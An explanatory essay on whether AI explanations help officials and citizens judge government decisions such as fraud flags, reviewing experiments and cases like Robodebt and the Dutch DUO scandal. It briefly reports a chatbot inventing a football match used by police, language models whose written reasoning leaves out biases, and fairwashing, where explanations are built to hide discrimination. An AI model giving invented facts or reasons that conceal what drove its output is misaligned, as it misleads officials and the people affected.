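Citizens bear the harm when the government makes a mistake. Under the Robodebt scheme, the people who kept their money were those who distrusted the calculation enough to look for old payslips. If the scheme had sent out friendly, well-written letters in 2016 explaining that the department had compared each person's reported earnings with tax data, more recipients would probably have trusted the letters and paid debts they did not owe.

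Explanations can have a similar effect even when nobody intends to mislead. In a 2025 experiment on explanations of credit decisions, the FCA, the UK's financial services regulator, found that extra information about how an algorithm works may please consumers but make them less able to challenge errors. The FCA warns that this depends on the context and recommends testing explanations before using them.

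To test whether explanations make trust more warranted, a study has to vary the system's reliability, measured in the way that matters to the people affected. The fraud model described earlier handles nearly 95 percent of claims correctly, but only about 25 percent of its flags are right. Everyone who receives a letter about suspected fraud has been flagged, so the 25 percent figure is the relevant one for them. An experiment that told participants the model was "95 percent accurate" would encourage them to trust its flags more than they should.

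A good experiment might therefore show people flags from two models, one whose flags are usually right and one whose flags are usually wrong, with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. The invented ratings below, from 1 to 7, show what an encouraging result would look like:

| Average trust in the flag | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 in 100 flags are right | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
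| 25 in 100 flags are right | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

A researcher who tested only the better model would see trust rise from 4.0 to 4.8 and might report that explanations build trust. One who tested only the worse model would see trust fall and might report the opposite. The bottom row is more useful because it shows whether people can tell the two models apart. The empty explanation raises trust by half a point but doesn't help people distinguish the better model from the worse one.

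The loan study partly follows this design. Its participants worked with more than one AI system, including one called the "Good AI". Experts' trust matched how good each system was. Novices' trust depended most on whether there was an explanation at all. This is discouraging because most people who get a letter from a benefits agency are novices, although the study is preliminary.

People may read rating questions differently or give the answer they think the researcher wants. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) therefore measures how far people rely on the AI, and compares counterfactuals that name a single value with ones that give a range. Only the ranges reliably increased reliance, and the effect disappeared when the researchers hid key facts about the case. Greater reliance, like greater trust, is not good in itself, because it hurts people when the system is wrong. If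 explanations led people to rely on AI only when it was right, their decisions should improve, but Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found that explanations add little to what people achieve with the AI's advice alone.

Citizens rarely "rely" on a government system; they accept or contest its decisions. A better measure for them would be how often they contest wrong decisions compared with right ones. Suppose a new letter cuts appeals from 30 percent to 20 percent of recipients. If the missing appeals were hopeless, the letter has saved everybody time. If they came from honest claimants who were wrongly refused, those people have lost money they were owed, and a survey might well record the result as a rise in trust.

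A citizen who is flagged is in a worse position than an official to judge how much to trust the flag. An official sees hundreds of flags and can learn from the wrong ones, but she sees only one. An explanation of how her income, address and missing form produced a score of 70 does not show how often such scores are wrong. The agency could tell her this by adding a sentence such as "About three in four people who receive this letter have done nothing wrong." That would lower her trust in the flag and give her a good reason to look for her payslips.

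## Do explanations help officials catch the machine's mistakes?

Explanations do not reliably help officials catch a system's mistakes. In some experiments they made no measurable difference, and in others people who got explanations were more likely to follow wrong advice. The better results mostly come from tasks where the explanation gave people something they could check themselves.

### Following and overruling

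Agencies often answer worries about bad outputs by pointing to the official, who can overrule the system. This protects people only if the official can tell good advice from bad. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong:

| | Official follows the advice | Official overrules the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate | Under-reliance: the official rejects a correct answer |
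| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: the mistake goes through | Appropriate: the official catches the mistake |

The kitchen hand told the truth, so the flag on her claim is wrong advice. An official catches the mistake by cancelling the flag instead of sending her a demand for repayment.

Automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, leads to over-reliance. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that complex tasks and time pressure may make this bias worse, and that having to answer to others reduces it. Algorithm aversion, an undue reluctance to take a machine's advice, leads to under-reliance. Selective adherence, the habit of following advice that fits one's beliefs and ignoring advice that doesn't, can lead to either.

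A count of correct decisions does not show which of these is happening. Let p be the share of advice that is right, r the rate at which an official follows right advice, and w the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Then

share of correct decisions = p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − w)

The fraud model in the earlier example flagged 650 claims, of which 160 were fraudulent, so p is about 0.25. An official who confirms 90 percent of both the correct and the incorrect flags rightly confirms 144 and rightly rejects 49, for a total of 193 correct decisions, or 30 percent. A colleague who confirms 90 percent of the correct flags but only 20 percent of the incorrect ones makes 144 + 392 = 536 correct decisions, or 82 percent.

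Suppose an explanation makes officials more willing to follow any advice, so that r and w both rise by the same amount k. The share of correct decisions then changes by k(2p − 1). If the system is right 95 percent of the time, the share rises by 0.9k. If it is right half the time, the share doesn't change, and with the fraud flags it falls by about half of k. A researcher who tests explanations on a very accurate system can therefore find that they improve decisions even if they only make officials follow advice more often. To rule this out, the researcher has to report the results for right and wrong advice separately, and many don't.

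### Thirty visa cases

*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the few experiments on government decisions to find a benefit from explanations. It used 30 cases based on the work of the Dutch immigration service, which decides on asylum and residence permits. Participants read the relevant law and then granted or refused each application.

Participants made some decisions without help. For others, they saw a recommendation from hand-written business rules and could look up the rules and the data behind it. For the rest, they saw a machine-learning model's recommendation with a confidence score but no explanation. The researchers built mistakes into both tools so half of the recommendations were wrong.

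They could not recruit enough decision-makers from the immigration service, so most participants were master's students on courses that prepare people for government work. "Experienced" participants were those who had once applied for a visa or permit themselves. These are the average numbers of correct decisions out of 30:

| | No algorithm | Machine learning | Readable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
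| Not experienced | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Experienced | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Janssen and colleagues tested these differences with an analysis of variance. It produces a ratio, F, that compares the variation between groups with the variation among people in the same group. Their table gives F values of 421 for experience and 86 for the type of help, but these are wrong. The researchers seem to have divided by the interaction term, 1.18, which measures whether the tools helped one kind of participant more than the other. They should have divided by the variance within groups, 8.33:

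experience: 496.67 / 8.33 = 59.6

type of help: 101.85 / 8.33 = 12.2

The corrected values are much smaller but are still very strong evidence that the type of help made a difference. If it made none, an F of at least 12.2 would occur in about one in 100,000 such experiments.

That result covers all three types of help together. For XAI, the comparison that matters is between readable rules and the opaque model, where the gap is 1.15 cases. With 60 people in each group, the standard error of that gap is

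√(8.33 × (1/60 + 1/60)) = 0.53

so the gap is about 2.2 standard errors. For a single planned comparison the usual threshold is about 2. For three comparisons, which is how many pairs the three types of help make, it is about 2.4. The advantage of readable rules is therefore suggestive but not secure. The calculation also assumes that the three groups of 60 were different people. The paper leaves this unclear, because it counts 180 results but also says that recruitment stopped at 30 experienced and 30 inexperienced participants.

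It is also puzzling that the tools helped at all, since advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss when there are only two options. Anyone who always followed it would have scored 15, while people with no help scored 23. By the formula above, following the advice more often cannot raise the score, so participants must have gained in some other way.

The rules may have worked as a checklist of which facts mattered and how the law applied to them, which participants could use even if they ignored the recommendation. The model's certainty figure may have shown which cases were doubtful. With either tool, participants may have reconsidered a case when the recommendation conflicted with their own view. The correct recommendations may also have been for hard cases and the wrong ones for easy cases, where participants could spot the error.

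The two tools also failed for different reasons. The rules failed on exceptions nobody had coded and on ambiguous wording, while the model failed because of mistakes in its training data. A missing exception may simply be easier to spot than an error learned from bad data. Janssen and colleagues conclude that people found more of the rules' mistakes, but they infer this from total scores and do not report the cases with wrong advice separately.

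They also conclude that XAI combined with experience helps people detect bad suggestions. But their results give no evidence that experience makes XAI more helpful. Readable rules added 3.1 correct decisions for inexperienced participants and 2.1 for experienced ones. Experience alone added 3.3, more than either tool, although in this experiment it only meant having been through the process as an applicant. If that helps so much, an agency might do well to spend some of its XAI budget on training.

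### Advice that officers already agreed with

Police officers have more settled views about crime than students have about visa cases. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested what happens when a system contradicts officers' views. They sent 124 Dutch officers descriptions of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended which of two places to block.

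From interviews with other officers, the researchers already knew which place most officers would choose. Cash machine robbers, for example, usually escape by motorway in fast cars. The system recommended either the expected place or the other one, with or without an explanation. The officers completed 294 descriptions in all and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7:

| Recommendation | No explanation | Explanation |
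|---|---|---|
| Against officers' usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted a recommendation more when it agreed with their own judgement, by an estimated 0.38 points. Explanations raised trust by 0.13 points, but this could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.40. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

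The explanations were too general to be much use to officers. When the system recommended the place by the motorway, the explanation was that robbers often flee that way, which any officer knows. It included no fact about this robbery, such as a sighting of the car, that might have made a doubtful officer reconsider. The experiment suggests that general remarks will not overturn professional judgement, though specific evidence might.

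Selten and colleagues interpret their main result as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports a conclusion one has already reached. But the result could also arise without bias, because an unbiased officer would trust the system more when it agreed with them. Suppose an officer and the system each pick the better of two places 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right 64 percent of the time and both wrong 4 percent, so when they agree, they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or 94 percent. When they disagree, each is right half the time.

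The experiment cannot show whether officers catch mistakes, because it had no correct answer. A place counted as expected if officers thought the robbers would go there, but nobody knew where the robbers went. Without that knowledge, the experiment cannot separate officers' bias from good sense.

The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for bias in how people use predictions, in experiments published in 2023. In the first study, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This is evidence against a special deference to algorithms, though participants could still have deferred too much to both. In a second study, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher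 belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype negatively. Again, it made no difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

This is the most harmful form of selective adherence. However, a third study, of 1,345 civil servants, did not find it. The researchers ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials may become less alert over time.

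None of these studies tested explanations, but an explanation could feed the same habit. An official who already suspects people who often move house will find "new address: 15 points" a convincing reason to investigate the kitchen hand, while a colleague without that suspicion may wonder why an address should matter. West Midlands Police accepted Copilot's invented football match in much the same way, because it suited the case the force was making.

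Professionals sometimes rely on algorithms more than on people. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law. Many voiced doubts about algorithms, but when they forecast whether someone would reoffend, they gave an algorithm's advice more weight than advice from their peers or an experienced judge. When they decided on warrants, they relied on facial recognition more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. They preferred human advice only on sentencing, and only from prosecutors and experienced probation officers.

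The Dutch officers probably responded differently because they thought they knew more about the task. Officers are trained to judge where robbers go, but few people have learned to tell whether two photographs show the same stranger. A caseworker judging a fraud score may be more like the people comparing photographs. If so, over-reliance is a bigger danger in a benefits office than the Dutch police study suggests.

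### Text, charts or both

A different kind of explanation might still have changed the officers' minds. Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, compared several kinds. They asked 12 retired Dutch police officers, and then 180 members of the public, to decide where to send patrols. In each of eight rounds, participants read notes about an area, picked a hotspot, saw the AI's pick and made a final choice. Some got no explanation of the AI's pick, while others got a written explanation, a chart or both.

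The explanations were much more detailed than those in the escape-route experiment. They gave the main factors with percentages, the system's confidence and uncertainties, and whether another police force had seen a similar case. Even so, no format improved appropriate reliance by any of the study's measures. On average, the retired officers chose the correct hotspot in four of the eight rounds and members of the public in three.

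According to the researchers' plan for the eight rounds, always following the AI would have given the right answer four times, and always following the notes five times. The public had both the AI and the notes but scored lower than they would have by always following either one.

The same plan suggests why the explanations failed. Nobody can prove where a patrol would have done the most good, so the researchers decided which answer counted as correct. The AI had good data about the area in four rounds and poor data in the other four, and it was right in two rounds of each kind. A participant who used the explanation to judge the AI's data would therefore have learned nothing about whether to follow the AI.

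The useful clue was in the notes, which were right in all four rounds where they described long experience of the area. In the other rounds, the notes were right once and the AI twice. So a participant who followed the notes in those four rounds and the AI in the rest would have scored six. The experiment is good evidence that people can't get a correct answer from an explanation that doesn't contain one, but it is a weaker test of explanations that contain useful clues.

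Among the retired officers, those who saw text and chart together trusted the AI more, rating their trust at 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the rest. They did not make better decisions. With only 12 officers spread over four formats, one enthusiast could produce that gap in trust. Perhaps more informative, twelve people in the larger group said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they went with the AI's answer because working out whether it was right was too much trouble.

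### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can also do harm if it makes a wrong answer look well founded. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested for this effect in a task with clear right answers. They asked 200 people whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw a SHAP chart showing which features were behind the AI's answer. The AI was 98 percent accurate in testing, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was wrong on half the cars.

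On average, people changed 0.60 of their first answers from wrong to right and 1.00 from right to wrong. The AI therefore reduced the average number of correct answers by about 0.4 out of twelve.

The charts do not seem to have changed this much. The correlation between seeing a chart and making bad switches was only 0.105. Using the spread of the data, that converts to

0.105 × 1.380 / 0.501 ≈ 0.29

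extra bad switches for each person who saw charts, and a similar calculation gives 0.08 extra good ones. With 200 people, a gap of 0.29 could easily arise by chance.

Matschak and colleagues argue that this small total hides two larger effects that pull in opposite directions. In their model, the charts made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs went with more bad switches. Apart from those beliefs, perceived transparency went with fewer bad switches. In standardised units, the parts add up like this:

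0.173 = −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217

The first term on the right is the benefit of seeing how the AI works, the second is the harm from trust, and the third is the harm from shifted responsibility.

Although the researchers randomly chose who saw charts, they could not control who found the AI transparent. Someone who admires AI in general might rate it highly on everything and also switch to its answers more often. The sum above would then reflect that person's attitude rather than any effect of the charts. The part about responsibility is still worth taking seriously because it fits the older finding that people check machines more carefully when they have to answer for the result, and an official who thinks "the system decided" has less reason to check.

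*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gives more direct evidence about reasons written by language models. People followed an AI's predictions more often when a language model wrote arguments for those predictions, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Their accuracy did not improve, and their decision times became longer and less predictable. This is close to the case in which r and w rise together. It is also likely to happen if an agency has a chatbot write a paragraph supporting every fraud flag, because a chatbot can produce a fluent case for either answer.

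### Hundreds of experiments together

Chance can heavily affect the results of single experiments with 12 retired officers or 200 people judging car prices. In the largest recent attempt to pool such work, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find, read and extract results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

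The same team's earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered mostly older kinds of AI and found the same pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.23).

An official and a system together can do worse than the system alone. Suppose the system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the official alone in 80. The official reviews the system's answers, catches 6 of its 10 mistakes and wrongly overrules 12 of its 90 correct answers. Together they get 84 right. The official has caught most of the system's mistakes, as human oversight is meant to do, but has added twice as many as they caught. To improve on the system's results, the official needs to get better at telling which answers are wrong, not to trust the system more or less in general.

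Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI help improved people's performance more in experiments where the AI gave explanations. This is the most favorable statistical result for XAI in the pooled research, but it compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better systems or more suitable tasks. The team calls the analysis exploratory and did not adjust it for the number of features they examined.

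More importantly, the comparison is with people who had no AI at all, so it does not isolate what the explanation added to the advice. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations based on features or rules often did not improve decisions beyond what people achieved with the AI's prediction alone. Haag's more recent result was similar.

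Both findings could be true. A SHAP chart describes an answer the user already has, while a language model's explanation may include a fact or a step of reasoning the user did not have, in which case the explanation itself is part of the help.

The results also depend on how much room people have to improve on the AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that many early experiments used an AI far more accurate than the participants, which left few mistakes that people were able to catch. The visa, patrol and car price experiments were instead designed so that the AI was wrong half the time. An agency is unlikely to buy a system that it knows is so inaccurate, but it may own one without realising. The fraud model's flags are wrong more than half the time.

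### Making an answer cheap to check

People seem to weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation was easy to check. A larger cash bonus also reduced it. On this view, the twelve people who went along with the patrol AI were not foolish, because checking took a lot of effort and they had little to lose.

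The same idea fits several other results. In the visa experiment, people could compare each readable rule with the facts of the case. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations from a language model worked best on logic problems set in ordinary language. A reader can check each step of a logical argument on the page, but can't check a claim about a used car's value that way.

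Similar past cases can also help. Valerie Chen and colleagues had people judge someone's income from census facts or their occupation from a short biography. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which reuses the experiment, examples of similar cases were the only kind of explanation that improved overall performance in both tasks. For income, highlighting the important features led to worse performance than the control condition. Unlike a highlighted feature, an example gives people a case with a known outcome, and they can check whether it resembles the one in front of them.

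This pattern comes from comparing experiments that were not designed to test it together. But an agency can still use it to judge an explanation, by asking what the official could do next to find out whether the advice is wrong. In the kitchen hand's case, "income changed: 35 points" gives the official nothing specific to check, while "The tax record shows earnings of A$13,000, and her claim assumes none" raises a question that her payslips or one call to her employer would settle.

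The time saved by an explanation that identifies a specific record could determine whether officials check flags at all. Suppose it takes 3 minutes to look at that record and 20 minutes to search the whole file for the cause of a flag. An official with 200 flags to check in a week would need 10 hours with the specific explanation and 67 hours with a vaguer one. Since 67 hours is more than a working week, even a conscientious official with the vaguer explanation would have to approve many flags without checking them.

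The record must also be independent of the system's own calculation. Under Robodebt, an official who checked a debt against the tax office's yearly income figure would have found the figure correct and the division into 26 fortnights accurate. The mistake was the averaging, which only payslips or bank statements could expose. An explanation that sends officials back to the data the system used will make them more confident in results that contain this kind of error.

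Some designers try to make people think before they see the advice. Matschak and colleagues recommend that users record their own judgement first. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such steps reduced over-reliance compared with explanations alone, although people liked them less. Recording a judgement first would guard against automation bias, but an official who has just written down an opinion may defend it, which risks more selective adherence. Caseworkers would also have to spend extra time on every claim.

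Many government systems make predictions that officials cannot check against any record when they have to decide. An official can find out whether the kitchen hand worked in August, but not whether a released prisoner will offend next year or whether a burglary will happen on a particular street tonight. For such predictions, an explanation can at most help the official compare the score with other evidence, and it does not supply that evidence if the official has none. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County made this kind of comparison when they overruled many faulty risk scores.

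## Do explanations make decisions fairer, or only make them seem fair?

Explanations can change how fair a decision seems, but there is little evidence that explanations alone make decisions fairer. The question is hard to answer partly because researchers use "fairness" to mean at least three things. One is whether outcomes differ unjustly between groups, for instance whether a fraud model flags honest migrants more often than other honest people. Another is whether people feel fairly treated. A third is whether an explanation helps anyone notice that a system is unfair.

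*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) examined 175 articles and found that many claimed XAI promotes fairness without specifying which kind of fairness or for whom. A polite letter full of reasons might make the kitchen hand feel fairly treated, but if the model flags honest people like her twice as often as others, the letter doesn't correct that.

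### Feeling fairly treated

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested how the style of an explanation affects people's sense of justice. They wrote fictional cases in which a computer made a decision that went against someone, such as refusing a loan or freezing a bank account. They used four styles:

| Style | What a refused loan applicant might read |
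|---|---|
| Input influence (a feature attribution) | Your existing debts counted against you by 7 points |
| Sensitivity (a counterfactual) | With £2,000 more income, you would have got the loan |
| Case-based | A past customer much like you did not repay |
| Demographic | 30 percent of people in your income group did not repay |

In a laboratory study, 19 people discussed decisions that a computer had made about individuals. Many objected to judging an individual by statistics at all, however the decision was explained. Some accepted a refusal more readily when the explanation showed what the applicant could do differently.

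In the first of two online experiments, 325 people each saw one style of explanation, or none, across 12 cases. The style made little difference to their ratings of justice. In the second, 65 people saw four companies turn down the same applicant, each using a different style. This time the style affected the ratings, and case-based explanations got the worst ratings. The kitchen hand gets one letter from one agency, so the first experiment is closer to her situation.

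Neither experiment can show whether people judged fairness correctly, because Binns and colleagues invented the explanations without using a real model. The tests they report also seem to compare the four explanation styles only with each other, and to leave out a comparison with giving no explanation.

The outcome may affect people's sense of fairness more than the explanation does. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with five styles of explanation, in which perceived fairness depended more on whether the decision was favourable than on the style used. An agency that surveyed only successful claimants could therefore credit its explanations for a sense of fairness that came mainly from the outcome.

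### Spotting a model that uses race

To test whether explanations help people detect unfairness, researchers need a model they know is unfair. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a logistic regression on the Florida records used to study COMPAS, the American reoffending score. In one version, being Black had a weight of 0.177. That multiplies the model's estimated odds of reoffending by e^0.177 ≈ 1.19, enough to raise a 50 percent risk to 54 percent. For the other version, the researchers processed the records to reduce the bias, and the weight fell to −0.036.

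They recruited 160 online workers, who each saw six defendants with one of the same four styles of explanation. For two of the six, the first version would have made a different prediction if the defendant's race had been different. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made each prediction.

They rated the first version as less fair, and rated the predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others. Local explanations, which covered one defendant, revealed the difference between these predictions better than global ones, which described the whole model. The counterfactual seemed to work best because it stated outright that a different race would have changed the prediction.

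However, a third of participants thought using race was fair or had no objection to it, and they did not rate the first version lower. An explanation can show that a model uses race, but readers will mark the model down for it only if they think this is wrong. The advantage of counterfactuals in exposing the biased version became statistically reliable only after the researchers accounted for these views, so it needs a fresh test. The study also had no group without explanations.

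Counterfactuals can also fail to reveal racial bias. The weight on race raised the estimated risk of every Black defendant, but it changed the prediction in only 23 of about 1,000 test cases, all with estimated risks close to 50 percent. A defendant whose risk rose from 70 to 74 percent because of race would get a counterfactual that did not mention race. A global explanation listing the weights would show the bias to everyone.

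### True facts about a discriminatory model

Even crude discrimination can be hard to see if a display leaves out the reason for the prediction. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted whether people would pass the bar exam that American lawyers must take. Its only rule was that Black men fail and everyone else passes. Because most candidates pass, it was still right 93.7 percent of the time. A model that predicted a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8 percent of the time.

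Participants judged whether each of eight candidates would pass, with one of three displays to help them:

| Display | What it contained | People |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The model's origin at a prestigious university, the candidate's profile and the prediction | 28 |
| Model | All of that, plus accuracy statistics | 27 |
| Everything | All of that, plus charts of the candidate's grades and other facts, and three similar candidates with their real exam results | 28 |

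The added information was correct but useless for judging whether the model was fair, which is what the researchers mean by "trust junk". The charts of grades suggested that the model used grades. The similar candidates were shown with their real results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide the fact that the model predicted that every Black man would fail.

The paper reports F values, which can be converted into the share of the variation between people that is associated with the display they saw. With 83 people and three displays, that share is 2F / (2F + 80). For agreement with the model, F was 6.4, so the share is 12.8 / 92.8, or 14 percent.

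| Measure | Two smaller displays | Everything | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 69.5% | 82.6% | 14% |
| Trust score | 16.8 (Baseline), 20.1 (Model) | 25.3 | 11% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 26.4 | 34.2 | 15% |
| Rated the model fair across race, 1 to 7 | 3.9 (Baseline), 4.8 (Model) | 4.8 | 8% |

By convention, 6 percent is a medium effect and 14 percent a large one, although groups this small give only rough estimates. The evidence on fairness is weaker than the evidence on agreement. The displays made no reliable difference to ratings of gender fairness, general bias or ethics. The result for race had a p-value of 0.035, which would not be significant after a strict correction for asking four questions, but the written comments are consistent with it. With the baseline display, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than with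 either of the fuller displays, though nobody in any group worked out the rule.

Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have ranked race and gender highest, so their experiment is not evidence against feature attribution. It does give agencies good reason to distrust a supplier's dashboard that shows other information but not which features the model used.

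### When a postcode stands in for ethnicity

Feature attribution would have shown that the bar exam model relied on race, because race was one of its inputs. Most agencies would leave race out, but another input, called a proxy, can stand in for it.

Suppose a fraud model uses postcodes, and a town has two districts with 1,000 honest claimants each. Members of an ethnic minority make up 800 of these claimants in the north and 200 in the south. The model wrongly flags 10 percent of honest claimants in the north and 2 percent in the south.

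| Honest claimants | Flagged in the north | Flagged in the south | Total flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from the minority | 80 | 4 | 84 | 8.4% |
| 1,000 from the majority | 20 | 16 | 36 | 3.6% |

A flagged claimant in the north might read "postcode: 25 points". Ethnicity would not appear in the attribution because it is not an input, and changing only ethnicity in a counterfactual would not change the score. Both explanations would be faithful to the model, yet the model wrongly flags honest people from the minority more than twice as often. As Deck and colleagues point out, a low attribution for a sensitive feature neither guarantees nor rules out equal outcomes for different groups.

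The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a rule with this flaw to check whether students who claimed a higher grant for living away from home really did. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), the rule gave higher risk scores to younger students, vocational students and those living near their parents. The education ministry later said that students with a migration background tended to live closer to their parents, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*. Erasmus Magazine's *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused* reports that DUO at first maintained that origin played no role because the algorithm did not include it. The rule could be explained in one sentence, but the discrimination went unnoticed for more than ten years and affected over 350,000 students.

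The bias came to light when people counted outcomes. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023) reports that journalists surveyed lawyers who had defended students in 376 court cases, and the lawyers said that 367 of those students had a migration background. The national statistics office then supplied figures by origin, which showed that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often even when the risk of fraud was low, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). DUO's staff also made their own assessments, so some of the bias may have entered after the algorithm produced its score, and no explanation of the score could have revealed that part.

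In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The model that helped them predicted on-time repayment for 60 percent of the men they saw but only 40 percent of the women. One version of the model used gender directly. The other used the applicant's university, which could serve as a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

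| Effect of adding explanations | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Did people rate the model as less fair? | Yes | No |
| Change in the share of women whom people expected to repay | −13 points | −7 points |

Explanations helped people notice direct bias but not bias through a proxy, and in both cases people followed the biased model more when they saw explanations. Some participants treated the model's weights as information about the colleges. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college".

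The researchers then told participants that the model favoured men, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. Participants who saw explanations and learned both facts about the university model raised their share for women by 10 points. But their decisions were still not reliably fairer than those of people given neither explanations nor warnings, so the warnings mostly undid the harm from the explanations. An official who sees "postcode: 25 points" at least needs to know who lives in that postcode, though it would be better for the agency to fix the model.

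### Explanations built to look fair

Proxies can mislead people unintentionally, but some explanations hide bias on purpose, which researchers call fairwashing. A supplier can build a classifier that fools LIME and SHAP, or present a simple model as a readable copy of an opaque one. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes how developers can choose a copy that closely matches the original but looks fairer. If the original model discriminates in 3 decisions out of 100, a copy that agrees with it on the other 97 can omit all the discrimination and still seem highly accurate. Detection methods exist, but none can rule out fairwashing in general.

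Language models can leave a bias out of their explanations without anyone intending it. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the written reasoning was only loosely related to bias in the answers, with correlations mostly below 0.6. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes software that searches for biases missing from a model's stated reasons. The software suggests factors that might affect, say, a loan decision, varies them in a controlled way, and looks for those that shift the decision but rarely appear in the reasoning.

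### Explanations compared with audits

Defenders of XAI can reply that explanations have exposed bias. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes a study in which researchers used LIME to find that models predicting juvenile reoffending relied largely on static variables, which a young person cannot change. The researchers could then test ways to reduce the bias.

In one well-documented case, Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to predict welfare fraud. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, and the magazine Wired examined all 315 of the model's inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments. The Markup's *it takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) reports that the journalists could show how much a single fact, such as being a parent, changed a person's score. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023)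 reports that being a woman, being young or speaking limited Dutch also counted against people.

This was a success for explanation, but it depended on the city handing over the model. Welfare recipients could not even find out whether the model had flagged them. The journalists showed the public how the bias worked, but according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Rotterdam had already paused the system in 2021 after auditors warned that some of its data could produce biased outputs.

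An audit of error rates by group measures unequal outcomes directly. An auditor takes people who turned out to be honest, sorts them by ethnicity and compares how often the model flagged each group. The auditor does not need to know how the model works. Although the COMPAS formula was secret, the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS often overestimated Black defendants' risk. In the postcode example, an auditor would find the error rates of 8.4 and 3.6 percent without reading any explanations.

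But the auditor needs to know people's ethnicity, which many agencies do not record. DUO's critics had to rely on surnames and lawyers' impressions until the statistics office helped. The auditor also needs to know who was honest, and an agency usually learns this only about people it investigates. To estimate error rates for everyone, the agency would have to check some claims at random. Audits can also be manipulated, and *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that withstand manipulation as an unsolved problem.

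Even a perfect audit leaves open which differences are unjust. If p is a group's rate of fraud, c the share of fraud that the model catches and v the share of its flags that are right, then

share of honest people flagged = c × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

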